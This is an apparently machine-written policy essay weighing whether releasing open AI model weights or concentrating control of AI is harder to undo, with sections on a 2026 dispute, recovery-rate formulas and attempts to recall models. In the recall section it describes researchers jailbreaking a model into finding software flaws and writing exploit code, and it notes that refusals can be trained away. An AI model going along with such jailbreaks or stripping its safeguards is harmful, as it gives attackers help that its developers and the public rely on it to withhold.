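# Releasing AI model weights or concentrating control: which mistake is harder to undo

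## The two mistakes and the dispute over them

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a file of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine what the model computes from the text it is given. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them, using an enormous quantity of text, until the model predicts that text well. Training takes months and a great many expensive chips, but copying the finished file takes hours. Running such a model doesn't always require a data centre. Patience (2026) reported in *Edition 15* of an AI industry newsletter that Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model from Meta, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers.

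Anyone who trains a model has to decide who may hold the file. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer, or of a host with a licence from the developer. Customers send text in over the internet and get text back, and the company can watch that access, change it or end it. (Open weights is a looser standard than open source in the full sense, since a company can publish the weights and keep its training data and code to itself.)

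For most models, whether to release the weights is a question of business strategy. It becomes harder once a model can help someone do serious damage or give whoever has sole use of it a lasting advantage over everyone else. Nobody can recall published weights, and it may be just as hard to dislodge a government or company that has gained exclusive control of advanced AI. Releasing weights and restricting them can therefore each go wrong permanently, and the usual advice to take the cautious option and correct it later does not help determine which option is cautious.

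### What a developer gives up by publishing

Training usually has two stages. The first produces a base model, which can plausibly continue any passage of text and already has most of the knowledge that the finished product will have. In the second, called post-training, the developer trains the base model further on example conversations and graded answers until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Anyone with the weights can remove those refusals with more training, usually for a small fraction of what the original training cost, and the model keeps its underlying knowledge.

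A developer that runs a model on its own servers has another safeguard, because it can see what people ask. If one customer keeps asking about the control software of power stations, the developer can notice and close the account. It can correct a fault in the model and move every user to the new version. It can also recall a closed model by switching it off for everyone. US export controls forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

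Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that developers who release a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update safety guardrails or prevent misuse, according to Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A safer version released later helps only if people install it, and someone using the original for a crime has no reason to. A cloud company that hosts an open model can still bar customers who misuse it, but they can move to another host or buy a machine to run it themselves.

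Keeping the weights private does not guarantee that the capability stays private, though. Someone may steal the weights. Rivals can also use distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. They ask the stronger model a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. A closed developer can look for customers who seem to be doing this and cut them off, but it cannot take back the answers they already have.

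### The two errors

One mistake is to publish a model that proves dangerous. Suppose a company tests whether a new model is useful for making biological weapons, finds that it is of little use, and publishes the weights. Eight months later, outside researchers discover that a modified version, with better software around it, can guide someone with modest training through work on a pandemic virus. The company takes down its download page the same afternoon, but by then copies are on thousands of machines in dozens of countries, some under new names. This is proliferation, the spread of an AI capability to many actors whom no one can supervise or cut off. Theft or independent copying can also cause it.

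The opposite error is to restrict access so far that a government or a few firms become impossible to remove. Suppose that after a frightening incident a government requires a licence to train or publish any model above a certain capability, and only three companies can meet the terms. Universities and smaller firms drop out, and the open models still in circulation fall far behind. Within some years the tax office, the police, the army and most large employers run on those three companies' systems. A president who wants to stay past the end of the term now has three companies to pressure, cheap surveillance of everybody, and far fewer clerks and soldiers whose refusal would matter, while the opposition has nothing comparable. This is entrenched control, in which people control advanced AI, and through it a state or a market, and others can no longer remove them by ordinary means such as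 elections, lawsuits or competition. In the extreme case, called lock-in, the arrangement persists for a very long time whatever anyone later wants.

No one has to act in bad faith at the start of either story. The company ran its tests, and the government was responding to a real incident. Both mistakes can also happen at once. A country could bar its own firms from using open models, which would narrow its market to a few suppliers, while criminals and foreign armies kept downloading the same models from abroad.

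### The dispute of July 2026

Both fears featured in a public dispute in the summer of 2026. In mid-July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that the release rattled investors and led Washington policymakers to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the Trump administration weighed sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distilling American models.

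On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became its public face. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among chipmakers and cloud companies as well as among model developers, and protect customers from dependence on a single provider. They also concede the main risk, which is that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

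The signatories answer that keeping models closed is worse. Closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If advanced AI depends on only a few of them, the result is "a small number of single points of failure", and a few providers control critical technology. Attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength to find and repair weaknesses. The signatories cite the history of open-source software, where many readers of the same code often found flaws that a single owner had missed.

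The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks, because openness helps outsiders find a problem but does much less to help them fix it in copies that other people hold. When volunteers find a security hole in an open-source web server, the people running the server want the repair and install it. But if researchers find that a published model can help make a weapon, the people they most need to reach will keep the old version.

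Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He denies that the company has ever sought a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for "permanent military superiority" or very deep repression at home. His second is that powerful models will be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will turn out to have bad aims of their own. He writes that open models may carry more of this second risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He argues that banning American businesses from using open models would not help, since the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.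 He instead wants to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The two texts agree on more than the quarrel around them suggested. Both oppose a ban, want targeted legal remedies for illicit distillation, and treat release as irreversible. Amodei accepts the letter's points about access and customer control, and its point about competition for at least some uses. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter makes a slightly weaker claim, that safety "may depend" on more people being able to test models. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials,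 while the defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

Both sides may be right about the cases they have in mind. A defender with a strong model can find and repair many flaws in their own software within days, but human bodies can't be repaired that quickly. However, a general-purpose model may be capable in both software and biology, and a developer who publishes it ordinarily releases both capabilities. Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can partly show what a model would do for an attacker, but the decision also depends on how much power a few people would hold if the developer kept the model closed, which testing cannot show.

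Amodei is more explicit about permanence than the signatories, who write about dependence and weak competition, harms that markets and courts have sometimes reversed. Their allies have gone further. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the letter, presented widely available AI on 28 July as a safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war*. Such a future is a greater worry than misuse only if those companies and governments would be very hard to remove from control.

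The two sides also fear control by different parties. Amodei worries about a foreign state, and he notes that its most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Whether American companies publish their weights would have little direct effect on that. The signatories worry about a few suppliers of closed models, but neither of Amodei's two scenarios involves an American company that nobody can dislodge. Someone could therefore agree with him that permanent authoritarian superiority is the worst outcome and still not know whether to release a given model.

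### Who gains from which answer

Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so it sells more when AI is used more widely. Its management told shareholders in Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) that open models "activate demand across the entire stack". Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* shows revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026 and $17.5 billion of investment in private companies and infrastructure funds, including makers of AI models that buy Nvidia's products. Nvidia also warns there that open-source AI could reduce demand if developers deploy it on competitors' platforms. So Nvidia has an interest in open models that run on its own chips. It also has a stake in Amodei's proposals. In 2025 it took a charge of $4.5 billion after the US government began requiring a licence to sell one of its chips, the H20, to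 China.

The other early signatories were server makers, cloud operators, venture funds and software firms. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. For such companies, a free model is an inexpensive input. Google and OpenAI, which do sell closed models, signed before the weekend was over, and by 3 August the copy of the letter on Microsoft's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories. Only days before OpenAI signed, Axios had described it and Anthropic as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open models. Google also rents out computing power and OpenAI also publishes an open model, so each has something to gain on both sides, and the letter commits its signatories to nothing.

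Anthropic did not sign. It makes its money by selling access to closed models, and a good free model limits what it can charge. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. In October it applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This tempers the commercial motive but does not remove it. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have accused the company of using safety to protect its business and warned that safety rules could entrench the largest firms. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition and says this was never his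 goal. But the measures he does support would also help Anthropic, since a crackdown on distillation would hold back cheaper rivals, some of which Anthropic accuses of training on the outputs of its models.

None of this refutes either side's argument, but it suggests giving the most weight to what each side admits against its own interest. A coalition that profits from open models admits that nobody can control them after release, and the head of a closed laboratory admits that open models strengthen competition and that a ban would have protected companies like Anthropic.

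### An order for the decision

Deciding whether to release or restrict a particular model, or judging someone else's decision, requires estimates that neither July text supplies. These estimates are easier to make in a fixed order, because each one depends on those before it.

1. Define recovery. A released model might count as dealt with only when every copy is gone, or as soon as defences have made the copies harmless. The same kind of choice arises for a ruler or a monopoly, and the standard should be equally strict for both errors.
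2. Estimate how likely recovery is in each case, and how many years it would take. "Irreversible" is too coarse a word for this, since some harms fade although nobody can undo the act that caused them.
3. Check whether one error would bring on the other. If a disastrous release would lead frightened governments to seize control of AI, the two risks need a joint estimate.
4. Work out the timing. The last moment at which anyone could prevent an outcome may come long before the outcome is visible, and it may come at different speeds for a release and for a slow build-up of power.
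5. Decide, and count in favour of waiting only what the decision-maker can still expect to learn, less whatever becomes harder to reverse in the meantime.
6. Choose the measures that carry out the decision, with a preference for those that leave both release and restriction possible later.

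## Deciding what would count as recovery

People who call something irreversible seldom explain what they mean. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on one or both concepts, and about three quarters of them gave no definition. Both sides of the July dispute likewise treat release as irreversible without defining the term, and neither estimates how long the harm from a dangerous model would last. A decision-maker has to weigh that duration against the harm of entrenched control.

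Much of the careful thinking about the word comes from environmental law and economics, where governments often have to choose between lasting damage and expensive precautions.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

Manson (2007) separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversibility" and asked whether each only describes a change or also judges it. For a decision about AI, it is more useful to ask whether the irreversible thing is an act, a harm or a decision.

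An act is irreversible if nobody can take it back. Publishing weights is irreversible in this sense, but withholding them is not, because a developer who keeps a model closed in March can still publish it in June.

A harm is irreversible if nobody can, in practice, end or repair it. An irreversible act doesn't always cause irreversible harm. Nobody can take back a published method of breaking into web servers, but it becomes useless once the servers' owners install the fix. Reversible acts can also add up to irreversible harm. In the earlier story of the three licensed companies, parliament had years in which it could have repealed the licensing law or cancelled the contracts, and the country could still have ended up with a president whom nobody could remove.

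A decision is irreversible if the people who made it can't change course after learning that they were wrong. The obstacle can be financial or political. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, measures a policy's reversibility by the share of its cost that society would recover by abandoning it. The economist Charles Sims counts political inflexibility as an obstacle alongside unrecoverable costs.

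Officials may also be reluctant to stop something they have started. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about federal agencies that commit to a project before studying its environmental effects. Breyer thought courts should often be willing to halt such projects early, because officials are less likely to tear down something nearly finished than something barely begun. A law that licenses AI developers could similarly become difficult to repeal. Parliament could still repeal it, but after ten years companies and officials would have built their businesses and careers around it.

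Environmental economists usually draw a simpler distinction, between irreversible damage and irreversible policy. A government that delays a limit on pollution may allow damage that lasts for centuries. If it acts at once and the pollution turns out to be mild, it has made power stations install equipment they can't easily resell. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, describe lasting damage as a reason to act sooner and unrecoverable investment as a reason to act later.

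They also describe two ways of modelling the damage. In some models, pollution beyond a threshold permanently exhausts nature's capacity to absorb it. In others, the only restriction is that emissions can't fall below zero, so a country can stop polluting but can't take back what it has already emitted. A developer that regrets a release is certainly in the second position, because it can only decline to publish its next model. We need evidence to know whether the harm also persists, because that depends on how well the rest of the world can absorb it.

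The economists' distinction fits AI imperfectly. In their models, an unnecessary precaution mostly wastes money. An unnecessary restriction on AI might do that too, but the greater worry is that it would give a few people lasting power, which would be irreversible damage as well as irreversible policy. Sunstein's example of climate policy is a closer parallel. Measures against climate change may push countries towards nuclear power, which could cause irreversible harms of its own, so regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A rule against irreversible harm doesn't help someone who must risk one such harm or another. In that situation, Sunstein advises assessing how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

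### The objection that everything is irreversible

Some economists have doubted that "irreversible" is a useful term. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls two replies that he and John Krutilla met when they argued in the 1970s that irreversibility should matter to economics. One was that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards, and the other was that nothing is, because with enough money and technique people can undo the effects of any decision or find a substitute for what they lost.

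Sunstein partly accepts the first reply. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost the afternoon for good, and if a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody will have the oil when they otherwise would have. Likewise, a laboratory that holds back a model for six months deprives researchers of six months' use of it. But the claim that every act is irreversible depends on describing acts very narrowly, and people usually care about something broader. Most researchers wanted a capable model to work with, and they will have one in six months. A trivial loss is also no reason for caution, even if it is permanent. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody proposes special precautions against it.

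He thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two concerns. They may want to keep their choices open while they can still learn something, and be willing to pay to do so. Or they may believe that the thing at risk, such as a species, is unique, so no sum of money would really replace it.

Fisher answers the second reply with the example of a dam. Dismantling it doesn't bring back the valley, because sediment has built up behind it and the banks may have slid into the reservoir. Some people also value an authentic landscape as others value an authentic painting, and won't accept a skilful copy. He concedes that burning coal or oil to generate the same power would be irreversible too, but other fuels can replace them, whereas the Grand Canyon may have no good substitute.

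Removing an entrenched ruler may not be enough to count as recovery. By then the independent courts and opposition parties that used to constrain rulers may have disappeared, and the new government would have to rebuild them.

### What the analyst has to specify

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what people lost. An analyst comparing the two AI mistakes should settle five points before estimating anything. The table shows one reasonable way to settle them.

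| | Dangerous release | Entrenched control |
|---|---|---|
| State to restore | The model gives attackers no more useful help than they had before | Others can again remove those in control through elections, lawsuits or competition |
| Who could restore it | Software maintainers, health agencies, police, hosting companies | Voters, courts, rival firms, dissenting officials, foreign governments |
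| Acceptable cost | Repairs, vaccines and security spending, but not the shutdown of ordinary computing | Litigation, strikes and lost output, but not a civil war |
| Deadline | 20 years | 20 years |
| Damage that would remain | Deaths, stolen secrets | Deaths, years in prison, institutions that nobody rebuilds |

Using a stricter definition of recovery for one mistake than for the other would decide the comparison in advance. If recovery from a release means that every copy is gone, a single forgotten hard drive makes the error permanent, even if the model on it can no longer hurt anyone. An analyst who used that standard but counted a dictatorship as over on the day the dictator died would be biased toward finding release harder to undo. It is just as easy to introduce the opposite bias, by counting a released model as dealt with once most servers are secure but refusing to count a monopoly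 as undone until the market looks exactly as it did before.

Choosing the deadline for recovery takes the same care. Buhr and colleagues cite a definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, under which a change is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. They also report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political time horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Two people using these different horizons could agree that a regime will last for 150 years but disagree about whether it is permanent.

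The last row is there because ending a harm doesn't repair the damage it has already done. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what can be done isn't enough.

### A common measure

Once the analyst has defined recovery, a rate can replace the yes-or-no question of whether an error is reversible. Let h be the harm that an error does per year at the start. The recovery rate, λ, is the yearly rate at which that harm fades or the yearly chance that something ends it, and zero means that it is permanent. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the analyst marks down harm for lying in the future. The expected total loss then takes two lines:

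Expected harm per year, t years after the error = h × e^(−λt)

Total, discounted to the present = ∫₀^∞ h × e^(−λt) × e^(−rt) dt = h / (λ + r)

The first line covers both meanings of λ. If the harm from a released model fades gradually as defences improve, e^(−λt) is the fraction left after t years. If a regime does the same harm every year until it falls, e^(−λt) is the probability that it is still in power after t years.

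Pindyck uses the same expression for pollution, replacing λ with the rate at which nature removes the pollutant. A constant yearly chance that something ends also works like extra discounting, as Pindyck (1998) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* for a model in which a catastrophe can strike at random and destroy everything of value.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works, except for the 4 per cent discount rate, which Pindyck considers a reasonable real, risk-free interest rate. The units of harm are arbitrary.

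| Illustrative case (r = 0.04) | h | λ | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, harm fades quickly | 10 | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| Entrenched control | 4 | 0.02 | 67 |
| Release, harm fades slowly | 10 | 0.05 | 111 |

In the first year, the release does two and a half times as much harm as entrenched control. If the release's harm fades at a rate (λ) of 0.5 per year, half of it is gone in about 17 months, and entrenched control, which lasts 50 years on average, does more than three times as much harm in total. If λ is only 0.05, the release's harm takes about 14 years to halve, and the release does more harm in total. The ranking changes at a λ of 0.11, where the harm takes a little over six years to halve. Two people who agree on every other number in the table could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how quickly defenders catch up.

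Pindyck found a similar sensitivity in an invented example about whether to adopt an expensive pollution policy now or wait ten years. Waiting was better if the pollutant decayed at 2 per cent a year, but acting at once was better if it decayed at 1 per cent.

These totals assume the error has happened, so comparing two decisions also requires multiplying each total by the probability of that error. With the figures in the first two rows, the expected losses would be equal if releasing were about 3.6 times as likely to go wrong as restricting. The formula does not provide evidence about λ for released models or for regimes.

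### What the measure leaves out

The formula assumes that harm fades at a constant rate, which may be wrong. Fisher describes how a leading economic model of climate change wrongly used a single decay rate for carbon dioxide, which implied that the concentration would return to its current level within a few hundred years. The surface of the ocean absorbs the gas fairly quickly, but the deep ocean absorbs it very slowly, and one calculation put the concentration after a thousand years at well over twice the current level.

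The harm from a released model could have a similar tail if most organisations repair their software within months but some hospitals and water companies never do. Suppose nine tenths of the harm in the first row fades at a rate of 0.5 and the remaining tenth at 0.01. The total doubles to about 37, and the slower-fading tenth accounts for more than half of it.

If the harm also grows at a rate g for as long as it lasts, the denominator becomes λ + r − g. If a regime became 3 per cent more harmful each year, perhaps because its surveillance kept improving, its harm would come to 133 instead of 67.

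A more serious omission is loss that later recovery can't repair. If a released model helps someone start a pandemic, λ describes how soon people stop dying but doesn't account for the permanent loss of those who have already died. The analyst can add a separate amount for such losses. In the illustration, adding about 48 would make the total loss from even the quickly fading release equal to that from entrenched control. Extinction doesn't fit the formula at all. With λ at zero and r at 4 per cent, the formula would put the total loss at 25 times one year's loss, which is absurd for an event that leaves nobody alive in any later year.

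Averages can also hide this kind of risk. A model that steadily helps fraudsters could have the same h as one that is almost always harmless but has a small chance of causing a pandemic. Partly for this reason, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, treats irreversible and catastrophic harm as separate problems. He recommends paying for flexibility when harm may be irreversible, and taking special precautions against worst cases as well.

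People will also disagree about h, because it measures deaths from an attack and the loss of self-government on one scale. Sunstein argues that treating unlike goods as interchangeable distorts what people value about them, but also that people trade such goods off all the time and that calling something unique doesn't make it infinitely valuable. An analyst can avoid choosing a value for h by asking how much worse a year of one harm would have to be to change the answer. If the harm from release fades quickly, it would have to be nine times as bad per year as entrenched control for the totals to match. If it fades slowly, it would only have to be one and a half times as bad. Many people who disagree about the value of h could still agree on whether it is above or below nine.

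At a discount rate of 4 per cent, harm a century from now counts for less than 2 per cent of the same harm today, so choosing that rate largely decides between a political and an ethical time horizon. The rate can also determine the ranking. With no discounting, the slowly fading release and entrenched control each cause exactly 200 in total harm, so the whole gap between 111 and 67 comes from discounting. The comparison with the quickly fading release depends less on the rate, since entrenched control stays worse at any rate below 30 per cent.

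The usual argument for discounting future harms, which Sunstein reports from the economist Thomas Schelling among others, is that later generations will almost certainly be richer and better able to deal with their own problems. This is much less safe to assume about people who inherit a government they can't remove than about people who inherit a polluted lake, because the government may control both their wealth and what they are allowed to do with it. An analyst who discounts the harm of entrenched control because its victims will be well off assumes away part of that harm. It is safer to compare the two mistakes at several discount rates, including one close to zero, and to report whether the ranking changes.

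## How far a release can be undone

Recalling a dangerous model, which means ending everyone's ability to use it, would be the quickest way to stop the harm from its release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the standard view that nobody can recall open weights, which is right for any model that more than a handful of people want. But a government or developer can still make a published model harder to find, more expensive to run or riskier for a business to use. How much each measure helps depends on which users it would stop.

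### How copies spread

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July as 96 files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Notebookcheck reported. Moonshot says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte to two bytes per parameter, the files would total 1.4 to 5.6 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive. Anyone who downloads them has an exact copy that runs without a connection to Moonshot.

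The developer of an open model may not know who its users are, so it would have no customer list for warning them if it discovered a dangerous fault. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models without paying any of their developers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Some people who download a model pass it on by uploading it to another site, called a mirror, or sharing it as a torrent. In a torrent, people who have the file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so there is no central server to shut down. Other people keep private copies that outsiders can't detect. IANS describes a Chinese military project that would use models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection.

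Users also train the models further on their own data or compress them to fit smaller computers, then publish the results under new names. By March 2026 the largest family of these modified models on Hugging Face descended from Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). A website can recognise an exact copy of a file by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, but changing a single weight produces a different code. Modified models can also end up inside commercial products. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one of Moonshot's models, and the public found out only after an independent developer worked it out.

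A recall works only if every copy is deleted, because anyone who still has one can make more. Suppose n people hold private copies and each would independently delete theirs on request with probability p. The chance that no copy survives is pⁿ. To use invented numbers, ten holders who are each 90 per cent likely to comply give a 35 per cent chance of a complete recall. With 1,000 holders who are each 99 per cent likely to comply, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Real holders don't decide independently, and those who want the model for a crime are the least likely to delete it, so the true chance is probably lower.

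### Attempts to take a model back

In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through various torrents. One user proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

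On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against a project named llama-dl, which it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. Other users had already copied the project so widely that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders. This made the model harder to find on GitHub but couldn't affect the torrents. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the full model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), published by Josh Hawley's Senate office.

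Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024. Its researchers deleted a model called WizardLM 2 a few hours after publishing it, because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

Some users organise to defeat removals. 404 Media found that when Civitai, a site for image-generating models, deleted models that imitate real people, users uploaded them to Hugging Face under generic names. They also built a website where anyone could enter a deleted model's fingerprint and get a link to the new copy. A host could have used the same fingerprint to block the file.

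None of these companies tried as hard as a frightened government would. Meta relied on copyright notices, and it had little reason to keep looking for copies of LLaMA after it published the weights of the model's successor that July. Microsoft had missed a routine test and had no evidence that its model was dangerous. If a published model had helped someone make a pandemic virus, police in many countries would search for copies, and most companies and hobbyists would probably delete theirs. The police would still have no way to find a copy on a disconnected hard drive, or to seize one in a country that refused to cooperate.

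### Whom the remaining measures stop

Removing a model from the main hosting sites stops people who wouldn't look any further. This can be worth doing when the harm comes from many casual users, as with harassing images, since a little inconvenience may deter most of them. It does almost nothing to stop a group preparing a biological attack, which would be willing to spend a week looking for a copy. Hosts also have to make the effort. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many similar ones up. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives control of these decisions to a company that sells more chips when open models spread.

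A licence gives the developer a legal claim against people who break its terms. Meta used such a claim against GitHub's users, and it could have sued a large company that built a product on the leaked model. A lawsuit is much less useful against someone who is anonymous or who already expects to go to prison if caught. Many developers also give up most of this power when they publish. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*), which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files.

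Pressure on cloud companies can reach more people, because the largest models need more memory than most users own. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many parameters as Muse Spark Open, the Meta model that Patience reported running on two desktop computers. One analyst told Scientific American that a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights gains the use of computing capacity other companies have built, which makes those companies part of its distribution system. Lawfare described proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". Liability would stop Americans who rent computing power in the United States, but not a foreign army with its own servers or a criminal who rents from a host abroad. It would stop fewer people as hardware gets cheaper.

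Governments can also deter respectable businesses from using a model. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a source who expected the administration to rely on procurement rules, public pressure and threats to use the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export controlled goods without a licence. A firm that wants federal contracts will probably comply. But being on the list doesn't stop a company from publishing models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, was already listed when it released what the National Institute of Standards and Technology called the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

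Export controls are a poor fit for weights that are already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that in January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule to control exports of certain closed weights, but excluded published ones. A developer can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads a public file. Just Security argued that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their customers, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. A model published from China also reaches American users as an import, which export law isn't mainly designed to control.

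Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Two obvious candidates are unpublished weights and the chips a laboratory needs to train its next model. Experts disagree about how well chip controls have worked. The analyst who spoke to Scientific American thinks they have limited Chinese laboratories' computing power, while Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed anyway. Even a perfect chip embargo would not withdraw models that have already been released.

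A general ban on using certain open models would be the bluntest measure, but Tom's Hardware judged that downloadable weights would make it nearly impossible to enforce. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, treats it as an open question whether anyone could implement such a ban. American courts might also object. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech protected by the US constitution, and thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they are. But even an unenforceable ban would change behaviour, because banks and universities would obey it.

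All these measures work best on people with something to lose. A government that responds to a dangerous release by threatening cloud companies and contractors will quickly deprive hospitals, researchers and security firms of the model, while the attackers it fears keep using their copies. A partial recall can therefore remove more of the benefit than of the harm. The recovery rate is best estimated separately for casual misuse, which takedowns might reduce considerably, and for determined attackers, whom they barely affect. Any recovery in the case of determined attackers has to come from defences that make the model less useful to them.

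### Recalling a closed model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work on software.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, though CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not asked for a general shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known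 American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government cited national security. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile users could jailbreak the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

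Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that the jailbreak was narrow. It argued that such a finding didn't justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a statute, through a transparent and fair process.

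On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The company promised government testers expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

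Microsoft and Anthropic both withdrew their models within hours, but only Anthropic's withdrawal worked. Anthropic could also make exceptions for trusted users, repair the fault and bring the model back for everyone. This flexibility is valuable even if the order was a mistake, because correcting it took less than three weeks.

But the recall may not have made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models on the one exploit from Amazon's report, and all of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, reproduced it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, anyone who wanted this kind of help could have got it elsewhere throughout the shutdown. Recalling a closed model removes a capability only if no other available model has it.

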